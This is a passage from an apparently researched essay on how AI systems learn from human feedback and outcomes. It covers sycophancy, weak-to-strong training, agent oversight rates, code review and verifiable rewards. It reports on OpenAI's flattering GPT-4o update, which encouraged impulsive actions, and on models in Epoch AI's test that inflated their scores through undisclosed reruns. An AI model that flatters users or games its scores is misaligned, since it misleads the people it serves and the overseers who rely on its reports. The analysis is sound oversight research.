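The paper highlights a 54% improvement for Gemini, but that is relative to an ordinary conversation, after which Gemini did worse than with no conversation. Compared with no conversation, Gemini improved by 19% and Claude by less than 4%. GPT-5 improved by a third over the better of the two alternatives. One real user also tried the system on ten cases, and the specifications again improved as the user answered more questions.

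Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. In one version, the only reward came from the simulated user. The model lost reward for each question the user answered with "don't care". This feedback is well chosen because people can say whether a question matters to them even when they cannot judge a specification.

Training on the user's feedback alone raised the average score only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. The score reached 55.9% when the researchers added rewards based on how well the specification matched the user's document. Training covered only the first two parts of the specification. On the other three, the user's feedback alone lowered the average from 50.0% to 48.7%, although the average rose slightly when GPT-5 wrote the specifications. Fewer "don't care" answers do not guarantee a better result, because a question can interest the user without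 uncovering the information the system most needs.

Small questions make each judgment easier, and training reduced how many the system needed to ask. But the user relies on the system to ask about everything important. If the system never asks what should happen to customers' data, for example, the user gives no feedback about it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding until it settles on the wrong goal. They do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

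Checking each part of a piece of work separately can miss faults that arise only when the parts are combined. For example, two parts of a program can each look safe but create a security hole when they run together.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

The methods so far try to improve the labels. Another approach is to accept poor labels and hope that a capable model learns something better from them. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a small model in place of human evaluators. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the large model with one trained on correct labels.

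The large model usually did better than the small model whose labels it was trained on, presumably because it had already gained much of the needed ability in pretraining. When the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, using a method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the labels, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks.

The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task most relevant to value learning. Training a strong model on the weak model's labels usually closed only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The approach therefore worked best on tasks with a clear right answer that the strong model could probably have found anyway.

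Of these methods, weak-to-strong training could save the most human time, because the labels can come from a small model, which needs almost no human time, or from people working quickly. Mallen and Belrose's results suggest adding some accurate labels to correct the remaining mistakes. This may be the most practical use of expert judgments when they are accurate but scarce.

This approach also requires the most trust, because the developer relies on the strong model to follow the labels where they are right and depart from them where they are wrong. Burns and colleagues could check whether it did because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see only that the model sometimes disagrees with its evaluators, which could mean that it has understood the task better than they did or that it has learned a different one.

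Consistent mistakes are again the greater danger. If hurried evaluators regularly approve invented statistics, a more capable model is also better at learning that pattern.

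## What deployed systems show

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this version partly on users' quick reactions to the model's replies. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then published two reports on what had gone wrong in training and testing.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one new version. Reinforcement learning adjusts that version using several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users.

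For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how changes that look harmless separately can combine. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight to users' reactions could therefore pass separate tests but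 together make the flattering reply win.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

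The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick by the standards of the theory on delayed feedback, but it could not undo any impulsive decisions that users had already acted on.

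### Plenty of feedback, of the wrong kind

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has not said how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it trained on. If one user in a thousand rated one reply a week, that would be 500,000 ratings a week, and two weeks of them would match the million or so comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. Users could also rate a reply within seconds of reading it. Neither the amount of feedback nor the delay in getting it looks like the problem here.

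A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone at that moment, and a flattering reply can do that as well as a useful one. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The A/B test could not correct for this because it relied largely on the same kinds of reaction, so users who enjoyed being flattered would raise both the training reward and the test result.

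The expert testers provided far fewer judgments, but they were right to be uneasy about the April 2025 update. This is consistent with the idea that a few careful judgments can be more useful than many quick ones. It is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If this happens often, their unease in April 2025 does little to show that they can tell bad updates from good ones.

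It is also unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, in which several changes "may have played a part". It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the effects of three changes properly, the company would have to train and compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination. It has published no such comparison. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate satisfaction was enough to produce false claims. That makes the thumbs ratings a plausible cause of the flattery, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed.

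OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for interested users. These changes make the company more likely to notice a bad model, but do not in themselves give the model better feedback to learn from. OpenAI also promised to change the training itself, by refining its methods to steer models away from sycophancy and by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

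Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up if people eventually notice that flattery has served them badly. But some people may happily return to a flatterer for years, and their satisfaction will not reveal the problem however long the developer waits. Waiting also brings back the feedback delay that thumbs-up ratings avoided.

### Recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos, products or news have faced this delay for much longer. A recommender system may have to respond within milliseconds, but Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that the true reward depends on what the user then does with the item, which may take weeks to determine. A service that makes 100 recommendations a second will make about 363 million in six weeks. Under the √(L/W) formula, ignoring constants, a six-week delay raises the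 share of value lost over a year from 5.2% to about 34%.

Clicks arrive much sooner, so developers use early signals to predict late outcomes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a method that splits the problem into parts to take advantage of such signals. In its simplest form, with one early signal that either occurs or does not, the prediction is

P(late outcome) = P(signal) × P(outcome | signal) + P(no signal) × P(outcome | no signal)

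Suppose a bookshop wants to recommend books that people will finish. It takes six weeks to find out whether a reader finishes a book, but the shop's app records on the first day whether they get past the first chapter. In past data, 40% of the readers who did so finished the book, compared with 5% of the rest. If 60% of readers get past the first chapter of a new thriller, the predicted finishing rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%. For a quieter novel, where 45% get past the first chapter, the prediction is 21%. The shop can start recommending the thriller after a day instead of waiting six weeks.

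This works if readers who get past the first chapter are equally likely to finish any book. If the thriller's opening is its best part, perhaps only 20% of those readers will finish it. Its true completion rate is then 14%, and the shop has spent six weeks recommending the worse book. A system that selects for the strongest early signals will tend to pick items like this, much as a system over-optimised against a reward model exploits the model's flaws. The shop can correct the second half of the formula when the six-week results come in, but publishers may have learned to write better openings by then.

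In Liang and colleagues' study, human shoppers gave two assistants almost equal ratings at first. Once they knew how their purchases had turned out, they rated the one trained on immediate feedback about one point out of five lower than the other. They learned those outcomes almost at once, so the study does not measure how large the gap becomes over weeks of real use.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners often lack a clear picture of which delayed outcome they want, and discover other measures they need to protect only after training has improved the one they chose. A recommender system also cannot directly observe its users' state of mind. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may be enjoying them or may be unable to stop, and the viewing record can look the same in both cases.

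### How often people check an agent's actions

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic AI system partly by how rarely people oversee it relative to how often it acts. The most detailed public figures on this oversight come from AI developers and mostly cover programming.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

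Approving 97% of requests would be reasonable if 97% of them were safe, so Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to find out whether people were checking. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

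The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for the automated check. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that asking for more judgments can make each one worse.

People may supervise agents without approving each action. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to intervening when something needed correcting. That may be right, although people who use a tool 750 times may have trusted it more from the start than people who gave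 up after 50.

Interruptions can contain useful feedback, but many are not judgments of the work. Anthropic's own model classified about 32% of interruptions as providing missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

People are less involved when AI agents do difficult work. Among actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex. A developer seeking good training data would distribute human attention in roughly the opposite way, because complex tasks presumably take evaluators longer to judge well.

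### More code, and less attention to each line

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If researchers did nothing but review that work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour an agent worked. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

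The same pressure shows up in code review, where programmers traditionally read each other's changes before adding them to a product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

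Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected or redirected Claude less and less over the past year, and takes this as a sign that the code works. Better code would reduce corrections, but so would less careful checking. The company's measure of success does not fully separate the two, because a model counts a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Some failed sessions could therefore be counted as successes because an engineer missed the mistakes.

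The team that builds Claude Code aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). A revert removes a change already added to the code, usually because it caused trouble. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

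Reverts and incidents are a sensible test for ordinary bugs because they depend on what the code did. A persuasive explanation from the agent cannot hide a crash. But an undiscovered security hole causes neither a revert nor an incident, and the same is true of a design that slowly makes the product harder to understand. A team could cut review time and accumulate such faults for months without seeing either number rise.

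Public software projects provide independent evidence. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. The amount of code that a regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024, before programming agents were common, and the period from late 2025 to June 2026.

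People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, usually with automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of that fall came from a change in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the typical rate was 40%.

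Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for those with it. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 36% to 46% as many comments, total comments stay about the same or rise by up to 30%. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with averages over many projects, but it suggests that reviewers are doing about as much as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Automated reviewers may also have removed simpler mistakes before anyone had to comment on them.

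*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it has an interest in showing that review is a problem.

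### What an approval is worth as a training label

These figures describe how people supervise agents at work. They would matter for value learning if developers trained on those supervisory decisions, as Cursor trains on users' responses to its coding model. An approval would then be a poor label, as Anthropic's figures can illustrate.

Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe commands and, like the paid testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%, and a refusal raises it only to 4.4%. A reward model trained on these answers would learn to predict approval for nearly every command.

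This example combines results from two different groups, and careful users would do better. But a person who clicks "approve" is also answering a different question from an evaluator. They may be in a hurry, know that they can undo the action, or plan to check the result later. Their approval shows that they allowed the action, but it doesn't show that they thought it was the best one available.

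Plans are a more promising source of feedback than permission prompts. Users reject 39% of plans, so each answer could carry up to 0.96 bits of information, compared with 0.19 bits for a permission prompt that people approve 97% of the time. Users also see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction takes little effort, and one decision covers many later actions. The feedback is still incomplete if the agent departs from the plan or the plan omits something important.

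Records of ordinary use cannot show whether more human review would have produced a better model. People choose how much to review, and they probably review less when the agent is reliable or the task is unimportant. An agent that receives little review might therefore have a good record even if review helps. To test whether it does, a developer could randomly assign different levels of human review to otherwise identical training runs and compare the resulting models.

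Companies also choose which figures to release. OpenAI argues that developers should be required to publicly track their progress in automating research, and describes its own measurements as preliminary. Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading AI company had published a measure of how well its staff understand the work their agents produce. Such a measure matters because people can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Anthropic's August 2026 figures class 26% of its research and development as led by Claude, which means that a person has this supervising role.

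### Oversight research and laboratory practice

Researchers have spent years developing scalable oversight, which includes debate and other ways to help people supervise systems they cannot easily judge. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using such protocols in production. Companies keep much of their training private, so some may use these protocols without saying so.

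The finding also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. If the term covers any training in which a model judges another model's output, the finding is too strong, because Anthropic has long described training Claude partly on a model's judgments of how well outputs follow written principles. The finding is easier to defend if the term covers only debate and similar protocols that aim to make the final human judgment more reliable.

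InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (November 2026) describes automated checks, AI review and human approval according to risk. This process directs scarce human attention to the changes that seem to need it most, which is one aim of scalable oversight. But deciding which code goes into a product is different from supplying the judgments that train the next model.

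Bodkin and colleagues also say that they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which overlooks some of the research on training. Ye and Benton's experiments address this problem, but they used small models and a model in place of a human expert, so a company could not assume that the method would work with human experts and its most capable systems.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving a team of Claude agents the problem of weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company deploys. The agents could propose ideas, test them and get scores as often as needed because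 people had chosen a problem with known answers and written the scoring rules in advance.

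## Comparison with tasks whose outcomes can be checked

The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training had a checkable task, meaning one whose result a program, a rule or a prompt real-world outcome can score. Learning from outcomes works best when the learner can make many attempts, gets results promptly, has a score that measures the real goal, and can afford to fail. Tasks differ greatly in how many of these conditions they meet:

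| Task | Attempts | Results | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Millions | Within minutes | Measures the goal | Cost nothing |
| Code with tests | Millions | Seconds to hours | Measures part of the goal | Cheap before release |
| Computer-checked proofs | Millions | Seconds to hours | Measures the goal, if the formal statement is right | Cost computing time |
| Personal advice | Many users, few chances each | Weeks to decades | None that people agree on | Fall on the user |
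| Research planning | Few | Weeks to years | Noisy | Waste time and money |
| Public policy | Very few | Years | Disputed | Can harm millions |

### Training on answers a program can check

Language models can learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r by comparing it with a known solution or running it against tests. Training then uses each answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

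advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the two that pass the tests get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two that passed have an advantage of 1.73 and the six that failed have an advantage of −0.58. Training makes programs like those that passed more probable and programs like those that failed less probable. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

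The model therefore needs enough attempts to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries, finding a success takes about 100 checks. A program might do these in minutes, but a reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need five hours. People still have to supply the problem and its solution or tests, but only once, because the program can reuse them for any number of attempts.

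In chess, the result comes only at the end of the game, so the learner has to work out which moves helped. A lot of practice makes this easier. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) compared people and learning algorithms as they searched a small grid for the most valuable of four targets, playing the same grid 40 times. Two of the algorithms started out worse than people but eventually did better, partly because people explored less. A chess program can play millions of games. If it plays against a copy of itself, it keeps winning about half of them, so the results stay informative as it improves.

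Proofs can meet all four conditions. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal argument and rejects false steps, however persuasive they are. But it checks only the statement its users enter, so a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem.

### Advice, research plans and policy

A popular chatbot may advise millions of people about their careers, but each person learns the result of only one choice, and perhaps only after years. A nurse who retrains as a teacher never finds out how another ten years of nursing would have gone. A developer could compare nurses who retrained with nurses who stayed, but the two groups probably differed from the start. Even with a good comparison, the developer would have to decide how to weigh a lower salary against more time with family, and nurses would disagree about that.

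Failures in research planning are less harmful, since a bad plan mostly wastes money and time. The main difficulties are the small number of attempts and the lack of a reliable score. Peer review could provide a score, but its decisions depend partly on luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model could learn from a score this noisy if it had enough attempts, but each attempt might take weeks of experiments.

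Policy can fail all four conditions, although some policies are easier to judge than others. A city that redesigns a junction can count the accidents there within a year or two. The effects of a school reform may take decades to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it worked.

Some outcomes may also be too irregular to predict. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself is impossible. If they are right, an AI system could receive every result promptly and still learn little, because new cases would not resemble earlier ones.

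### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

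AI agents did much worse when Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and extra computing for experiments. They did all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors, acting as conference reviewers, scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

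The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats or made narrower claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a measurable score, run by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

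A score was therefore not enough for the models being tested to succeed. Each attempt in Epoch AI's test required training a model, which limited the number of attempts. Random differences between training runs also made small improvements hard to recognise. In addition, the models being tested had presumably been trained on far more mathematics problems than complete research projects.

### Explanations other than feedback

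The two research tests differ from the mathematical successes in many ways besides feedback. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, whereas each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents had 144 hours, though it could delegate work to others. Failed attempts at famous problems also rarely make the news, but Kirgis and colleagues reported every run.

Checkability partly explains the difference in effort, though. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so about ten succeed. If the attempts are formal proofs, a proof checker can find the successful ones automatically, and developers can use them as training data. If the attempts are research papers and an expert needs two days to judge each one, finding the ten good ones takes 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. Developers have less reason to pay for thousands of attempts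 if they cannot tell which ones worked.

The design of the tests may also have hurt the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left so much of their budget unused. Repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software produced similar failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

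In Epoch AI's test, models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with original ones. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

Some of the weakness may be temporary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are increasingly hard to measure. Kirgis and colleagues cited an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models improved substantially within ten attempts.

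Even so, the newest models struggle with ordinary office work that is hard to score automatically. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

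Comparing tasks within AI research removes some of these differences. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier projects in which agents beat human experts at goals with a fixed score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as others had in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Open-ended research uses much of the same engineering, so the agents' failures there probably have more to do with judgment than with engineering. Better feedback might improve that judgment, but these studies do not test this, because they did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without feedback on research outcomes.

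### How people learn from outcomes

Research on human experts gives more direct evidence about feedback. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but largely agreed. They concluded that the expert needs long practice, feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", and an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues.

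Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet these conditions, and could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. For example, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he still felt sure he understood each new candidate even after results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

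An evaluator who compares chatbots' replies about disputes with landlords is in a similar position. After a thousand comparisons, the evaluator may be quicker and more confident, but has never learned whether a tenant got the deposit back. If firm, reassuring replies tend to lose tenants their deposits, the evaluator can't discover this through practice alone. A reward model trained on these comparisons has the same weakness.

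The reward model may still be more accurate than the evaluator. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. People weigh the same evidence differently on different occasions, while a model applies the same weights every time. But if a clinician consistently gives one symptom too much weight, the model will copy that mistake.

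### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly linked to the right action, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) illustrate wicked environments with a doctor in an early-twentieth-century New York hospital who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The predictions always came true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease.

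An AI adviser could receive equally misleading confirmation. Suppose it warns a user that a friend is losing interest, the user becomes distant, and the friendship ends. The user may then praise the warning, even though it helped cause the outcome, and hindsight feedback would reward the advice. Such feedback worked well for televisions because a television's resolution does not depend on what the chatbot says, but a friendship may.

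Hogarth and colleagues also compare the setting where someone learns a lesson with the setting where they apply it. For example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, the test will seem to predict success better than it does. These mismatches are systematic, so observing more employees may not help. Feedback from an AI system's users can have the same gap, because people who ignore its advice never find out how following it would have turned out.

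Developers can give evaluators better feedback to learn from by showing them outcomes. Hogarth and colleagues report that people judged probabilities quite accurately after experiencing simulated results, even on problems people usually get wrong. An evaluator could practise on old cases with known outcomes before judging new ones. This should help most when the new cases resemble the old ones, so practice on shopping advice may do little to improve judgments of career advice.

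### When people get feedback late

Even short delays can interfere with human learning. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort 600 rectangles of dots into two categories by trial and error. Some students found out whether they were right after every answer, and others only after every six. When the correct category depended on a combination of size and dot density that is hard to put into words, accuracy over the last 100 trials was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with deferred feedback. When only size mattered, accuracy was 85% and 84%, respectively.

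The real difference on the harder task may have been larger, because the researchers excluded people who had not learned the categories, which removed eight of 24 in the deferred group but only two of 20 in the immediate group. However, the deferred group had another disadvantage besides delay. After each set of six, they heard one tone for each correct answer and then a different tone for each mistake, so they learned how many answers were right but not which ones.

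*Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) avoided that ambiguity. Participants chose between colours or patterns worth different numbers of points. They saw part of each choice's points immediately and the rest one trial later, and the display showed which choice the late points belonged to. Both parts counted equally towards earnings, but the immediate part influenced later choices 2.4 times as much as the delayed part in one study and 1.4 times as much in another. In the first study, participants chose the better option 88% of the time when it also had the larger immediate part, but only 53% when it had the larger delayed part. The bias towards immediate points grew with practice.

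These delays lasted seconds, and the tasks were much simpler than judging advice. People who wait months for an outcome can keep records and discuss what went wrong, which may help them as much as a simple rule helped the students. But the results suggest that showing evaluators the outcome later may not be enough if they have already formed a strong first impression. A developer may need to show them the reply and its outcome together and ask them to judge the reply again.

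### Passing a test without reaching the goal

A test can show that a program does what the test requires, but not that anyone wanted that behavior. Suppose a shop asks for software that reduces refunds. A program that hides the refund button could run without errors and pass a test that counts refunds. To catch this, the people who wrote the test would have to think of the hidden button and add a check for it, so the score depends on their foresight as well as on the program.

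Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems, and that many programmers now also have AI write tests and check code. This saves human time, but a system that misunderstands a request may write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests.

A system can also raise its score without doing better work. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation in the results. Luck alone typically puts the best of ten such runs about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

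Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence did not support, and Sol also reported a negative result honestly. A single number to maximise may have made cheating more likely, but the experiments also differed in their instructions and software.

Developers can extend automatic scoring to open-ended work by having a model grade answers against written criteria, or by rewarding a model for answers that several of its attempts share. Yang and colleagues warn that such scores become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. If six of a model's eight attempts contain the same mistake, for example, rewarding agreement will reinforce it.

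### Whether skill carries over to value judgments

Practice on checkable tasks could help a system serve people's values. A model that reasons better may notice that a loan is unaffordable or that two promises conflict. It may also need fewer human labels, as larger models did in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. When people disagree only about how to reach a shared goal, better predictions may be most of what they need.

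However, human expertise often doesn't carry over from one task to another. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think this is normal. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily know where the skill ends.

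The research agents had a similar gap. AI reviews of their papers identified many of the faults that the human experts found most serious, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents then treated all of them as about equally important. Deciding how much different considerations matter is also a large part of judging what people want.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the missing training signal. They could not tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers it reviewed were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing it on good papers as well would show whether it can distinguish good papers from bad ones. But training on its verdicts would still teach the agents only that reviewer's standards.

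Developers could measure more directly whether training on mathematics and code improves a model's value judgments. They could ask copies of the model from before and after that training to predict how a piece of advice will turn out and which outcome the user will prefer. Better predictions of outcomes would show that some useful skill had carried over. If predictions of users' preferences did not also improve, developers would still need people's judgments to teach the model which outcomes to aim for.
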